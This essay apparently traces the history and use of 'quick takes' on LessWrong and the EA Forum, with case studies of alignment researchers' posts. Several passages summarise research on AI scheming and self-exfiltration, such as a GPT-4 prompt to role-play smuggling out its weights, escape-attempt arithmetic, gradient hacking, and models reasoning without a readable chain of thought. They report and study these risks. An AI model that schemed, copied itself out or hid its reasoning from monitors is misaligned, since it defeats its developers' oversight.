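# Posting half-formed alignment ideas as quick takes on LessWrong and the EA Forum

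## What quick takes are and how alignment researchers use them

A quick take is a short or quickly written contribution to LessWrong or the EA Forum, two public discussion sites. LessWrong began as a forum about human reasoning and now hosts much of the open debate on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The main format on both sites is the full post, which has its own title, page and topic tags. A quick take is technically a comment. It has no title and appears on a single page with the author's other quick takes. Quick takes used to be called "shortform", and many older pages still use that name.

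Many alignment researchers, including Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, use quick takes to publish opinions, forecasts and small results. Redwood is a nonprofit that studies the risks from AI systems whose goals differ from their developers'.

### How a take works

To post a quick take, the author types into a box and presses submit. The forum files the take as a comment on the author's quick takes page, which it creates automatically for the first take. Only the author can start a new thread on that page, but other users can reply, and their replies nest under the take as with any comment. Each take also appears in a site-wide stream of everyone's takes, so readers can find it without knowing whose page to visit.

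Readers can vote on a take in two ways. The karma vote changes a score that affects how visible the take is. The agreement vote records whether the reader agrees, so someone can mark a take as well worth reading but wrong. Karma may still partly reflect agreement, because LessWrong presents the karma vote as an "overall" judgement. Raemon, one of the site's developers, thinks the agreement vote helps a little to distinguish approval from group loyalty, but that people still give their strongest upvotes to whatever they feel a tribal pull towards.

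LessWrong also has labelled reactions, such as "Changed My Mind" and "Insightful". *How ForumMagnum builds communities of inquiry*, an essay about the software behind both sites, describes the labels as a way to teach newcomers what the site values. Raemon confirmed that this was one of his hopes for them. Another reason he gave was that users often complained about anonymous downvotes, and a reaction takes more effort than a downvote but less than a written reply.

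### From shortform feeds to quick takes

Users invented the format. For more than a year before the developers built it, some LessWrong members had been creating a post named after themselves and writing loose thoughts in the comments. Daniel Filan wanted *DanielFilan's Shortform Feed* to be a place for writing that was more like a comment than a post. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, opened *Habryka's Shortform Feed* to get himself to write more, ideally every day.

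These improvised feeds were hard to find because new entries usually dropped out of the site's list of recent discussion within a couple of hours. When Raemon asked users what they wanted, he noted that the obscurity suited some people, who could work on an early idea without others judging it at once. He wanted perhaps five times as many readers, but cared more about having a casual space. The name was also undecided. According to *"Shortform" vs "Scratchpad" or other names*, a discussion from before the launch, the team leaned towards "Scratchpad", partly because the entries often weren't short, though a scratchpad sounds like something to throw away.

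The term "shortform" won, and the feature was official by the end of July 2019. Raemon (2019), in *Shortform Beta Launch*, defined shortform as writing that is short or that took little time to write, so a long text can qualify if its author wrote it fast. He gave three reasons for the feature, all from his own habits. First, on Facebook he would stop after three to five paragraphs because the idea was complete, but LessWrong's blank page and handsome serif type made him feel he was supposed to produce a three-page essay, and the idea came out worse. Second, he wanted to brainstorm ideas that he could not yet explain well and that might not be good, in front of readers who had followed his thinking and could still contribute. Third, he sometimes did not know whether he was writing a passing thought or a treatise, and wanted to press submit without worrying whether the result was "good enough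 content".

The first version of the feature created the author's page automatically, added a stream of takes with the latest replies under each, and put each day's top five takes on the page that lists all posts. One commenter objected that this was functionally an open thread, a catch-all discussion post of the kind the site already had. The reply from the developers' side largely conceded the point. The mechanics were the same, and only a true-or-false flag in the database distinguished a shortform comment from any other. The feature was meant to add a feeling of ownership, since the page and the threads on it belong to one author.

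The EA Forum, which runs on the same software, then adopted shortform too. Its staff expected shortform to replace their occasional open threads and hoped it would encourage people to explore ideas before they had answered every counterargument. One user asked whether it was okay to reply on someone else's page, since it felt like private property. The answer was that replies so far had been friendly, with some pushback but no point-by-point criticism.

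On 29 June 2023, Agnes Hasselblad (2023) announced on behalf of the EA Forum's team, in *agnestenlund's Quick takes*, that "shortform" was now called "quick takes". She wrote that many users had not understood the old name and that the feature had been hard to find and read. Quick takes now had their own section on the forum's home page, the frontpage, with a box for writing one. Authors who didn't want their takes shown there could deselect the frontpage tag.

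Raemon admitted that shortform had not quite worked as he had hoped on LessWrong. It was too buried, and he was not getting discussion from the people he most wanted to hear from. The EA Forum's frontpage section seemed to have helped a lot, and he thought LessWrong might copy it. He was replying to the *ForumMagnum* essay, which had described shortform as a kind of zoning that gives casual writing its own area so that the rest of the site stays serious. Raemon had instead wanted people to feel comfortable posting unpolished ideas anywhere on LessWrong. When he found that they didn't, he built one place where they might. He accepted that such a place could suggest that loose thinking was unwelcome elsewhere.

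LessWrong later adopted the EA Forum's term "quick takes", but "shortform" is still in use. Shlegeris's page is titled *Buck's Shortform*, and a notice on it describes it as a special post for quick takes.

### What researchers put in their takes

Shlegeris, who posts as Buck, opened *Buck's Shortform* (2019) on 18 August 2019, within weeks of the launch. Around September 2025 it held 24 of his takes on the Alignment Forum, a sister site that shows only part of what its members post on LessWrong, so his full total is higher. He took up the habit gradually, and 19 of the 24 takes were less than three years old.

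Alignment researchers' use of quick takes is a matter of habit. Neither forum has a written rule about what they are for, and nobody has to post one before a full post, but researchers repeatedly use them for the same few purposes.

One use of quick takes is to comment on something a company has published. On 27 May 2026, Daniel Tan, an alignment researcher who collects his takes on his own website, reacted to a blog post by the AI company Anthropic about how it shapes the motivations of its model, Claude. Tan found the post sparse and guessed that AI companies have alignment research they can never publish because it would reveal how they train their models. Writers also use quick takes to make factual accusations against companies. Habryka stated in his feed that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep those agreements secret. He said he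 was relying on private information he could not share, so readers had only his word for the claim.

Quick takes often contain forecasts, many of them loose. Around 2024 Shlegeris argued that people in AI safety underrate a scenario in which the first AI systems powerful enough to transform the economy are fairly obviously scheming, that is, working against their developers while pretending to cooperate, and the developers deploy them anyway, out of recklessness or competitive pressure. He reasoned that escaping even a careless company might be hard. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, it would take about 69 attempts to reach a 50% chance of at least one success, and by then the staff would have seen a good deal of evidence. He also supposed that training on those examples might change the models too slowly to stop the behaviour. If he is right, better tests for scheming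 are less useful than they seem, because everyone will already know about it. The take gives no date or probability for the scenario. When Habryka replied that this had been his default expectation for years, another user, Matthew Barnett, asked whether he would count himself wrong if the models in use one to five years later were not obviously scheming.

An older take by Shlegeris, from about 2020, fits Raemon's three paragraphs well. It is about how expecting a slow "takeoff" should affect forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Takeoff is the passage from today's AI to AGI. In a slow takeoff, AI becomes very valuable well before AGI arrives, which speeds up the economy and should bring AGI sooner. But someone who expects a slow takeoff also expects to see enormously profitable AI first, and will read its absence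 as a sign that AGI is far away. Shlegeris wrote that slow takeoffs "cause shorter timelines, but are evidence for longer timelines", and added that the point felt really obvious once he had written it down.

Shlegeris posts small experiments and results less often. In one take from about 2023, he shared a prompt in which he asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, to imagine being a disloyal programming assistant inside an AI company, waiting for a good moment to smuggle out a copy of itself. He wanted to measure one skill that a real betrayal would need. Another take from about the same time reports, in two sentences, a result he reached with his colleague Fabien Roger. A neural network learns through a "backward pass", which calculates how each of its internal numbers should change. Shlegeris and Roger showed that a network made of standard parts can implement a simple machine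 with a memory inside that calculation, which lets it store facts about its training data and adjust its behaviour to them. The result is relevant to "gradient hacking", the worry that a model might steer its own training. Shlegeris called the construction "pretty artificial" and offered it as a starting point for others.

Quick takes suit conceptual distinctions, which can be explained in a few lines. Around November 2024, Shlegeris separated two things that people call AI "misuse". In one, weak actors gain the power to do great harm, as when terrorists use AI to design a biological weapon they could not have made alone. In the other, people who are already powerful gain far more power over everyone else, as when a head of government stages a coup against the country's own institutions or the chief executive of an AI company seizes control. The two problems need different remedies. A user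 called jbash pointed out that security against theft doesn't stop executives who are authorized to use the model, and Shlegeris added the point to his text.

Some takes are drafts that their author may never finish. Shlegeris opened one from about 2021 by warning that friends had already read it and raised many issues he had not addressed. In it he wrote that even if researchers got every proposed alignment technique working together, he would not feel confident of building a superintelligent system that was both safe and able to compete with unsafe ones. Elsewhere he uses an "epistemic status", a note on how sure the author is and how much work lies behind the text. One of his reads "speculative". In another he writes that he is mostly right about the main thrust but probably wrong in some of the specific arguments.

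Researchers also post some takes so that they have something to link to. Around 2024 he prefaced one by saying that it was not particularly original and that he wanted "somewhere to link people" when making the point. He introduced another, from about December 2024, by saying that he had needed to link to the text, so he might as well make it public. This seems to work, as thirteen posts on the Alignment Forum had mentioned his page by September 2025.

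Shlegeris has also used the page to announce a conference, to list ideas he had been "historically wrong about", and to ask for help with mathematics. The mathematics request, from about 2023, concerned a game in which Alice sets the rates at which two random alarms go off. Bob must run both processes for half a second each, but he can shield them for only *t* seconds in total. Bob wins if an alarm goes off during shielded time or if neither goes off, and Alice wins if one goes off during unshielded time. A user called harfe solved the symmetric version: Alice should set both rates to ln *t* / (*t* − 1), Bob should split his shielded time evenly, and neither can then gain by changing strategy. Shlegeris had wanted an asymmetric version, but by then he had found a way to convert it into the symmetric one, and he promised harfe credit in the write-up.

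### Takes, full posts and the choice of forum

Greenblatt's full posts show that the two formats differ little in content. His LessWrong profile lists twenty between 1 January and 10 September 2026, and several are no longer than a substantial quick take. In a two-minute post of 11 February, he distinguishes AI systems that spend more computation on the same task from systems that spend more because their tasks are larger. In a three-minute post of 1 January, he reports that recent language models can connect two or three facts without writing out a chain of thought, the reasoning text that normally comes before a model's answer. In a four-minute post of 11 April, he describes what would make him expect powerful AI much sooner. Any of these could have been a quick take, but publishing them as full posts gave each one a title, its own page and a place in the main list.

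Both men post mainly on LessWrong. Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, has 29,557 karma there and 791 on the EA Forum, although he lost access to an earlier EA Forum account. His profile on the EA Forum directs readers to LessWrong.

Shlegeris has explained his absence from the EA Forum. He finds many of its users poorly informed about AI, and many reject his premises, such as that transformative AI may well arrive within 5 to 15 years and that an AI takeover is a serious possibility. He considers such disagreement reasonable, but would rather discuss what follows from those premises than argue for them again, and he finds LessWrong much better for that. The forum's culture also seems toxic to him, and he expects hostility because he is a moderately influential safety researcher and executive. He says that other effective altruists in the San Francisco Bay Area who work on AI mostly stay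 away too, and that anyone can check this by comparing how often the prominent ones comment now and how often they did several years ago. He calls it a shame that the forum is not a better place for people like him to post.

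## Speed and feedback

The main argument for posting an idea as a quick take, and not waiting until it is a full post or a paper, is that other people get to see it sooner. The argument needs three premises:

- Some claims lose much of their value within days.
- Publishing early lets other people correct a claim or act on it.
- The correction is worth more than the polish the author gave up.

The reasons for posting quickly don't apply to every idea. An argument about slow takeoffs will still be relevant in a year, whereas an estimate of how far the Chinese model Kimi K3 trails its American rivals will be out of date when the next model comes out. Whether a mistake gets corrected depends on who happens to read the post. An author who could have caught a mistake by rereading one source for ten minutes gains little by letting strangers catch it.

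### The GPT-6 Astra take

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's tests, abilities and risks, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This matters because developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, and they can't read reasoning that the model never writes down.

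Greenblatt responded with a take of a few short paragraphs. He wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics without writing out its reasoning, where earlier models could manage only basic word problems, and that this was extremely concerning if the test results were representative. His biggest worry was contamination, meaning that the test problems might have been in Astra's training data, so that the model was recalling answers rather than working them out. He guessed that the jump came from a change in architecture that gave the model more "serial depth", roughly the number of steps it can compute in sequence before it has to write something, but he also considered an ordinary increase in the scale of training. He expected the chain of thought to stop being a meaningful tool for oversight if the next few generations brought similar jumps.

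He posted the same words on X on the day of the release. The next day, Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) included his two most alarming sentences but not the warning about contamination.

The alarm was based on an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, that Astra's "time horizon" without written reasoning was 30 minutes. This means the model correctly solves half of the problems that take a person 30 minutes. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a long commentary on the release, quotes AISI's warnings that contamination might have inflated the estimate and that the testers had little time.

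Better evidence arrived quickly. On 7 September the Think Fast researchers ran Astra on 37 benchmarks from their existing suite of tests for reasoning without a chain of thought. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The researchers had earlier forecast, from data up to April 2026, that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

Their estimate depends heavily on one assumption. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, so the suite was too easy to show where the model starts to fail. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take a person 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This cut the central estimate from 150 minutes to about 19. They conceded in the comments that the method was not very principled, but argued that Astra still does badly on some short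 puzzles, such as sudoku, so there must be long tasks it can't do at all. A commenter replied that a 60% success rate on tasks of two to four hours would not be surprising, and that the data supported only a horizon "somewhere north of 8 minutes". The raw scores, which don't depend on the assumption, also rose sharply. On competition mathematics, Astra got 77% right without written reasoning, compared with 39% for the older GPT-5.5.

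Astra may have seen any benchmark that already existed, and none of this addresses that contamination. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani tested for it by writing new questions that chain several facts together. To answer one, the model must identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Astra answered correctly in all 20 attempts, and Sol 30% of the time. On a longer version, which goes from Einstein's birthplace to a river and then a capital city, Astra fell to 20% and Sol to zero. Astra never did worse than Sol on any of the 24 prompts. Subramani suspected contamination at first but no longer strongly does. But Astra also failed some questions that people who know the facts could answer in under two minutes, so its time horizon in mathematics is a poor guide to what it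 can do in other areas without writing out its reasoning.

AISI returned to the subject on 2 December. In AISI's own account, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Astra could solve problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the earlier models tested could solve only those that take such a student about 6 minutes at most.

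Greenblatt's guess about the cause is harder to judge. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki (2026) reports OpenAI research which found that models that are better at predicting text before any further training reason better without a chain of thought, and that some architectural changes also help. This supports both of Greenblatt's candidate causes but doesn't favor either one. Subramani leans towards architecture, because a model that loops information back through the same layers has several chances to look up a fact it has memorized.

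The take has held up well, and contamination now looks like a smaller problem than Greenblatt feared. People were still investigating the claim three months later, so it had not lost its value within days, but waiting would have lost the chance to influence first reactions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was trying to calm the discussion the day before the release, and another team was running fresh tests four days after it. Greenblatt had no measurements of his own, so a longer version a week later would have had to start from that team's results. OpenAI was also still editing the system card. Its change log shows that it revised the alignment section on 9 September to explain, among other things, which tests it had built after training. Nothing in the log ties the revision to any critic, but criticism in the first week could at least have reached people who were still working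 on the text.

An older take of Greenblatt's fits the first premise better. The day after Anthropic announced that its "ASL-3" security protections were in place, he pointed out that the company had loosened the requirements nine days before. The standard no longer had to stop employees with any access to the systems that process a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, from stealing them. Anthropic called the change minor. Greenblatt wasn't sure it was, because outsiders couldn't tell how many employees it covered. The information was most useful while people were judging the announcement, and a careful post a month later would have come too late for that.

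### Influence and coincidence

In 2025 Greenblatt complained that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI said nothing about whether they train against the chain of thought, while OpenAI claimed it did not. Training against the chain of thought means penalizing a model for what it writes there, which might teach the model to hide its bad reasoning while keeping the bad behaviour. He conceded that some versions of the practice might be fine but wanted companies to disclose whether and how they did it.

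He found Anthropic's silence particularly striking because its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was otherwise very thorough and even had a section on whether the model's written reasoning is faithful. He thought the omission was, naively, some evidence that the company was training against the chain of thought and didn't want to disclose it. He said he wanted to make companies "feel some heat" for withholding important information and to reward those that disclosed things that made them look bad.

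Anthropic then clarified the point in its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, and Greenblatt thanked the company in a follow-up. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025 and Haiku 4.5 on 15 October, so the clarification came at most sixteen days after the quick take.

Evidence besides the timing suggests that the take helped. The question was narrow, Anthropic had left it out of one system card and answered it in the next, and a company can add a few sentences to such a document in two weeks. But Greenblatt did not claim credit in his follow-up, and he reported a change at only one of the three companies he had named. Other people, including Anthropic's own staff, may have been asking for the same thing. It is reasonable to believe that the take contributed, but the public record doesn't establish it.

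A later take shows that timing alone is worth little. In 2026 Greenblatt wrote that the public has very little confirmed information about why the leading AI systems end up behaving as well as they apparently do. He wanted to know which parts of training make Anthropic's models follow the company's "constitution", its written account of how they should behave, or make OpenAI's models follow its equivalent. He thought people with the right contacts could get a rough idea from rumours and private information, but everyone else understood much less. He asked companies to be much more open, while accepting that going first was presumably against any one company's commercial interest.

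Just after Greenblatt posted this request, Anthropic published "Teaching Claude why", which contains much of what he had asked for, though in his view not nearly enough for a complete picture. He called the timing amusing and treated it as a coincidence. He was surely right, since a body of alignment research takes much longer than that to write up. But the publication matched his request about as well as in the Haiku case and followed it sooner, so anyone judging influence by sequence alone would have to rank this as the greater success.

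### The village idiot and Einstein

The best test of the value of correction is an exchange that began in August 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong and was among the first people to write at length about the danger of advanced AI. He is known for a chart that puts the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side on a scale of intelligence that extends far beyond both. Someone on X wrote that recent years had proved the "tiny gap" completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the gap, partly out of youthful idealism, but added that AI had still crossed it in less than 7% of the field's 75-year history.

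Shlegeris copied the exchange into a quick take. He had long considered the chart the most obvious case of Yudkowsky and his circle being badly wrong about how AI would go, and he said that as far as he knew they had never publicly reckoned with it. Adam Scholl objected the same day. He understood the original post to be about how much intelligence is possible in principle. He thought we can learn little about that from the differences between familiar minds, and he couldn't see what recent evidence had changed.

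The next day Shlegeris conceded that Scholl was "totally right" and that he himself had been sloppy. He had thought Yudkowsky was admitting an error about how long, hard or expensive it would be to get from one level to the other. He wondered whether Yudkowsky had misread his own old post in the same way, since Yudkowsky's later tweets fitted that reading. Three days after that, Yudkowsky commented that Shlegeris had understood him correctly the first time and had nothing to retract. Yudkowsky had meant that he was wrong about how long it would take to get from one level to the other.

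The first correction was partly mistaken, and a second correction fixed it. Scholl had a good point about the original post, but that didn't mean Shlegeris had misread the tweet. Over four days of discussion, the participants separated two claims that the chart makes easy to confuse, one about the size of the scale and one about the speed of travel along it. They also settled what Yudkowsky meant, because he was there to answer.

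They settled much less about AI. Shlegeris had asked why Yudkowsky got this wrong and how the admission changed his views on the rest of the problem, and Yudkowsky's reply addressed neither question. Another user, TsviBT, disputed that current systems have reached even the village idiot's level in any sense that matters for whether they might soon kill everyone. The thread also doesn't make it easy for a casual reader to come away with the right answer. Around September 2025, Shlegeris's comment backing down had 22 karma, compared with 14 for Yudkowsky's comment telling him he hadn't needed to.

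If Shlegeris had polished the take first, rereading the old post would probably have shown him the ambiguity. But to learn which meaning Yudkowsky had intended, he needed an answer from Yudkowsky himself, in public or by email. The third premise holds here only because Yudkowsky happened to read the thread.

### Who gives the feedback

That kind of luck depends on the right people being willing to take part. For questions about AI companies, they often work at those companies, and many LessWrong users think such work endangers everyone. Greenblatt discussed this in a quick take, arguing that LessWrong has various problems but that it would still be better if much more of the discussion on X moved there.

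Some of the replies from company staff were warm. One employee reported far fewer attacks on LessWrong than on X, and recommended that colleagues post and read there more. The employee said LessWrong might be an echo chamber, but a different one from their own. They also admired the site for welcoming them, and couldn't imagine a vegan forum letting meat company employees post, even those working on humane treatment.

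Sam Marks, who works at Anthropic and was speaking only for himself, said he posts less than he otherwise would because of how some discussions go. He usually joins to talk through a point he thinks is important, but sometimes the others lose interest in whether the point is right, assume that it is, and press Anthropic, through him, to act on it. He especially dislikes it when they assume he holds the company's "house belief" on a topic. He suggested that critics spend longer on the question, keep advocacy separate, and write that they understand many Anthropic staff to believe something, rather than attribute the belief to whichever employee is in the discussion.

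An OpenAI employee replied more bluntly that rudeness on LessWrong would not make them quit or work differently, but could make them stop reading and posting. They said people who wanted to impose social penalties on lab employees should do it elsewhere. Another user disagreed, arguing that the community also uses LessWrong to work out whom to trust and that discussion there affects decisions at many organizations, so people should gain or lose standing for what they do.

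These replies probably understate the problem, because people already driven away by the hostility were not there to complain. A quick take can get a dozen replies within a day without reaching the few people who know whether it is true.

Greenblatt's own remedy would slow public criticism down. He wanted LessWrong users to respond to research more as researchers normally do, which for many kinds of concern means emailing the author first and seeing whether they fix the problem before criticizing it in public. He also asked for less needless rudeness, though not necessarily less hostility. One respondent agreed with him about nearly everything else but supported posting criticism publicly straight away.

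The two positions suit different kinds of take. An email to Yudkowsky might have spared Shlegeris a mistaken retraction, but other readers would then have missed the distinction that came out of it. In the chain-of-thought take, Greenblatt was trying to put public pressure on a company to disclose what it does, and a private request would have removed that pressure. The courtesy he proposed was for research problems that an author might simply fix. In those cases, waiting a few days usually does readers little harm, unless they are about to act on the faulty result.

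## Lower barriers and the problem of noise

Posting an idea early sacrifices polish only if the author would otherwise have polished it. Often the author would instead have written nothing, because a full post is too daunting, and a rough take is better than nothing. But readers have limited time, and making posting easier also lets in more weak material. Whether lower barriers help therefore depends on how well the forums sort what is posted.

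### Ideas that would never become posts

A LessWrong user told kave, one of the site's moderators, why full posts feel harder to publish than quick takes. The user found it odd that takes are harder to search than posts, yet "a ton of the best content ends up there". They said this was because a full post feels official and its author feels vaguely bad if it does poorly, while quick takes "feel emotionally cheap". The publishing process added to the pressure of a full post, because moderators decide whether each one goes on the frontpage and the user disliked waiting for the decision.

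A member of the site's team agreed that the wait was too long, and had trained a simple statistical model to predict moderators' decisions. LessWrong later let software make the decision almost immediately, with moderators checking it afterwards. Authors are left in less suspense, but they can still fail in public.

The EA Forum's team tries to lower the same barrier for full posts. In 2022 it first ran Draft Amnesty, a period when authors can publish unfinished work without apology. Tremlett (2024), in *Announcing Draft Amnesty Week (March 11-17)*, invited unpolished drafts, posts whose authors weren't sure they agreed with them, and drafts that had become too unpleasant to finish. The team held two such weeks in 2025, introducing the second in *Announcing Draft Amnesty Week (October 13-19)*, and another starting on 23 February 2026.

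In *Draft Amnesty* (2026), the organiser offers authors the "reputational cover" of a special week. Drafts carry a coloured tag, and readers can filter them out. Authors may say that they skipped part of the argument because the background reading put them off, but they still have to make themselves understood. A bullet point like "Insert moral knowledge stuff" is no use to anyone. The organiser once used the week to publish a post that they had worked on for months and would not otherwise have posted. So fear of judgement can also stop people from publishing finished work, and a format for fast writing only partly solves that.

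When the team first proposed the event, one commenter objected that the forum needed more quality and less volume. Another replied that a hastily assembled list can contain important ideas, and cited an off-the-cuff post as still among the best references on effective altruism and systemic change. The first commenter accepted that such posts exist but doubted that the average draft would be good.

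Both of them could be right. Suppose one rough post in ten is excellent. The forum gains from having all ten posted if readers can find the good one without reading the rest, but if they have to read everything, they may well lose more time than the good post is worth.

### Readers' attention

Even careful authors lose readers when a forum gets busier. One EA Forum user complained that a post that took five months and hundreds of hours of work had stayed on the frontpage for less than a day, and that they could get more engagement with five minutes' work on a post that linked to something else.

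In November 2025, LessWrong's team ran Inkhaven, a residency whose participants publish a blog post every day for a month, and measured the sudden increase in volume in *Metric haven quick stats on how Inkhaven impacted LessWrong*. The number of posts on the site rose from 477 to 749 (57%), and the number of words rose 45%. Only 24 people drove the increase. The median karma of everyone else's posts fell from 16 to 13. One reader reported fatigue and was extremely glad when the volume dropped again, and another had considered unsubscribing from several participants because their posts were low quality.

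A fall of three points is small, given how much more there was to read. It also doesn't show that the other authors' posts got worse, since readers may have had less time for each one. The figures are also for full posts, and a weak take probably takes less of a reader's time than a weak post, because it is usually short enough to judge at a glance.

Neither forum team appears to have published comparable figures for takes, such as how many people write them or how often they lead to useful discussion. A member of the EA Forum's team called the addition of takes to the home page really successful, and cited LessWrong's decision to copy it as further evidence. A LessWrong developer thought the change had led to a substantial amount of good discussion that would not have happened otherwise, but had not checked any numbers. Both work on the sites, so their approval is weak evidence. The EA Forum's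 overall usage fell steadily from early 2023 through 2024, so adding takes to the home page in June 2023 did not reverse the decline. It may have slowed the decline, but the overall trend isn't enough to tell.

### What votes reward

Both forums rely mostly on karma to sort posts. The organiser of *Draft Amnesty* tells authors who doubt the value of their drafts to post them anyway and "defer to the karma system". This works only if enough people vote, and for the right reasons.

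Quick takes used to get too few votes for their karma to say much about their quality. While the feature was still called shortform, a LessWrong user observed that many takes stayed between 1 and 4 karma. A full post had to be seriously flawed to stay that low, but good takes also stayed there, apparently because hardly anyone saw them. Frontpage display should have eased this problem by bringing in more voters.

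More votes don't help if people vote for the wrong things. In November 2025 the blogger eukaryote, a coach at Inkhaven, wrote an essay for participants who were upset about which of their posts had succeeded. Some had rushed out a piece before midnight and seen it reach the front page of Hacker News, a popular technology site, while their carefully researched work went mostly unread.

The essay's explanation is that quick pieces tend to have qualities readers like. They are short and casual, need little background, and are often about something odd the author noticed. They may also take a bold position, while a laborious piece is full of qualifications. None of these qualities makes a piece more likely to be true, and leaving out qualifications may make it less likely.

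But eukaryote did not think readership measures value. Few people cared about eukaryote's summary of an 83-page report on biosecurity, but one of them was a major funder in the field, who said it was useful. Similarly, an alignment result that matters to twenty specialists can easily get less karma than a complaint about an AI company that everyone on the site can understand.

Kaj Sotala, a long-standing LessWrong author, replied with the karma of his own posts, which gave mixed evidence on whether effort earns karma. Three high-effort posts had 2, 44 and 57 karma, while three others, on psychology and meditation, had 241, 295 and 336. Two medium-effort posts had 50 and 299, and a low-effort post about trusting bad feelings about people had 163. Sotala attributed much of the difference to audience, because he had written the three successful high-effort posts specifically for LessWrong readers.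 He had also written the post with 57 karma for them, but thought its main point had been unclear.

Nine posts by one author can't establish a general rule, but they do show that LessWrong voters don't simply punish effort. Another author in the discussion found that their most researched posts were nearly always their most popular. Both eukaryote and Sotala were writing about posts in general, not quick takes. But if voters do favour brevity and boldness, quick takes should benefit more than most posts.

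Ruby, a LessWrong moderator, featured the essay on the site and wrote that it raised the question of what LessWrong's reward signals encourage. He thought eukaryote had described the current situation, and he invited posts about what the site should try to reward.

Some badly reasoned posts also get upvoted. In *rohinmshah's Shortform*, the alignment researcher rohinmshah estimated that perhaps once or twice a month he saw a fairly highly upvoted post whose reasoning was basically wrong. This is one reader's judgement, and he didn't say how many popular posts he read in a month. But since such posts can score well, a high score is at most a reason to read something.

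### What belongs on the frontpage

After LessWrong began showing quick takes on the frontpage, kave posted a notice about a "rash of highly upvoted quick takes" that broke the frontpage guidelines. The moderators want the frontpage to show writing that will still be worth reading later, but many of these takes were timely ones that discussed politics or the community's internal affairs, or promoted something. In kave's view, they were fine or even good to write but didn't belong on the frontpage.

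LessWrong treats quick takes as frontpage material by default, without reviewing each one. A full post starts as "personal", which keeps it off most people's frontpage until it passes a review. Quick takes therefore face a weaker check than posts, even though they are held to a lower standard. One user joked that a take was apparently "Not good enough for a post, good enough for front page". Moderators can still move a take to personal after it is published.

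The moderators planned to remove unsuitable takes more actively, though they did not start reviewing every take. That day, kave had already removed several. As far as kave knew, each followed a full post on the same topic, and moderators had already classed most or all of those posts as personal. People were using takes to get back onto the frontpage. Another participant cared less about the exact guidelines than about people bypassing them to promote things.

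Another, older reason for the rule was that web forums tend to drift towards news and arguments about themselves. Newcomers who see mostly that on a first visit may leave, or they may stay and conclude that this is what the site is for.

Some users objected to the removals. Readers can choose to see personal posts on their home page, but they had no such option for takes, so removed takes disappeared from the page even for people who wanted them. One user asked the moderators to stop until they had built the option. kave replied that the change would stay but promised to keep track of that drawback. Another user said, unhappily, that they would now write such takes as full posts, so the change restored the old barrier for at least that user.

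The rule also conflicts somewhat with the argument for posting quickly, since a strict preference for lasting material would count against takes such as Greenblatt's on Anthropic's loosened security requirements. Moderators could reasonably remove repeats of posts they had already kept off the frontpage while still allowing timely takes that add new information.

### New users and AI-written submissions

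Moderators set a lower barrier for established users than for newcomers. When LessWrong was raising its quality standards, a user asked whether they should stop posting rough thoughts as shortform. A moderator told them not to worry, because established users know the site's culture and basic arguments, so their unpolished ideas have a decent chance of being valuable. The moderator was much less keen on rough work from newcomers, and said that even the high-effort posts of some new users were not very interesting.

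Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, had considered limiting newcomers whose work wasn't quite good enough to quick takes, but opposed the idea because their takes would then appear all over the site. Another user went further, suggesting that people should have to earn the right to post quick takes, which are harder to filter and get less scrutiny than posts.

Readers save a lot of time by judging people on their record, which explains why quick takes work so well for Shlegeris and Greenblatt. They work worst for an unknown person with a good half-formed idea, who may be the most likely to give up on writing a full post.

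AI-written submissions have made it harder to give that person a chance. In mid-2025 Raemon wrote that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts about having discovered some emergent, recursive process while talking to a chatbot. A colleague counted about 8 a day, up from an average that was once below 1. One user spent 20 minutes asking several chatbots where to publish this kind of material, and they all suggested LessWrong.

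Eight months later Raemon was seeing fewer of these and more reports of machine-learning experiments that people had run with a chatbot's help. The authors often admitted they weren't experts and said they had tried to check their work. The reports sounded plausible at first glance and looked much as an honest beginner's first attempt would. The moderators disagreed about whether a couple of them were legitimate.

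In 2026 LessWrong, which already barred first-time writers from submitting any AI-generated text, tightened its rules for everyone else. Authors must now put text that an AI wrote or substantially edited in labelled blocks, and software automatically rejects posts with too much unlabelled AI text, including those by established users. The rule for newcomers has not changed, and a first post made up mostly of labelled AI text is unlikely to be accepted. The announcement describes the automatic check as applying to posts and doesn't mention quick takes.

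The policy exists because readers take a person's words as evidence of what that person believes. If someone asks an author why they are so confident of a claim, "I didn't write that sentence" is a bad answer. One moderator had a different worry, that authors implicitly vouch that each sentence they publish is worth the reader's time, and stop vouching carefully when an AI writes the sentences.

The policy could also discourage a useful way of publishing ideas. Neel Nanda, who researches the inner workings of AI models, often dictates a rough draft, has an AI turn it into prose, and edits the result. He feared he would have to label several of his most popular posts as AI output. The site's staff told him those posts were fine and that cleaning up a dictated draft was different.

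The EA Forum (2026) chose a milder policy. Since 3 July, software has labelled each post according to how much of it an AI seems to have written, and readers decide whether to keep reading. The moderators considered relying on karma alone but rejected the idea, because some AI-written posts look good and readers have to spend time on them to find out that they contain hardly any ideas.

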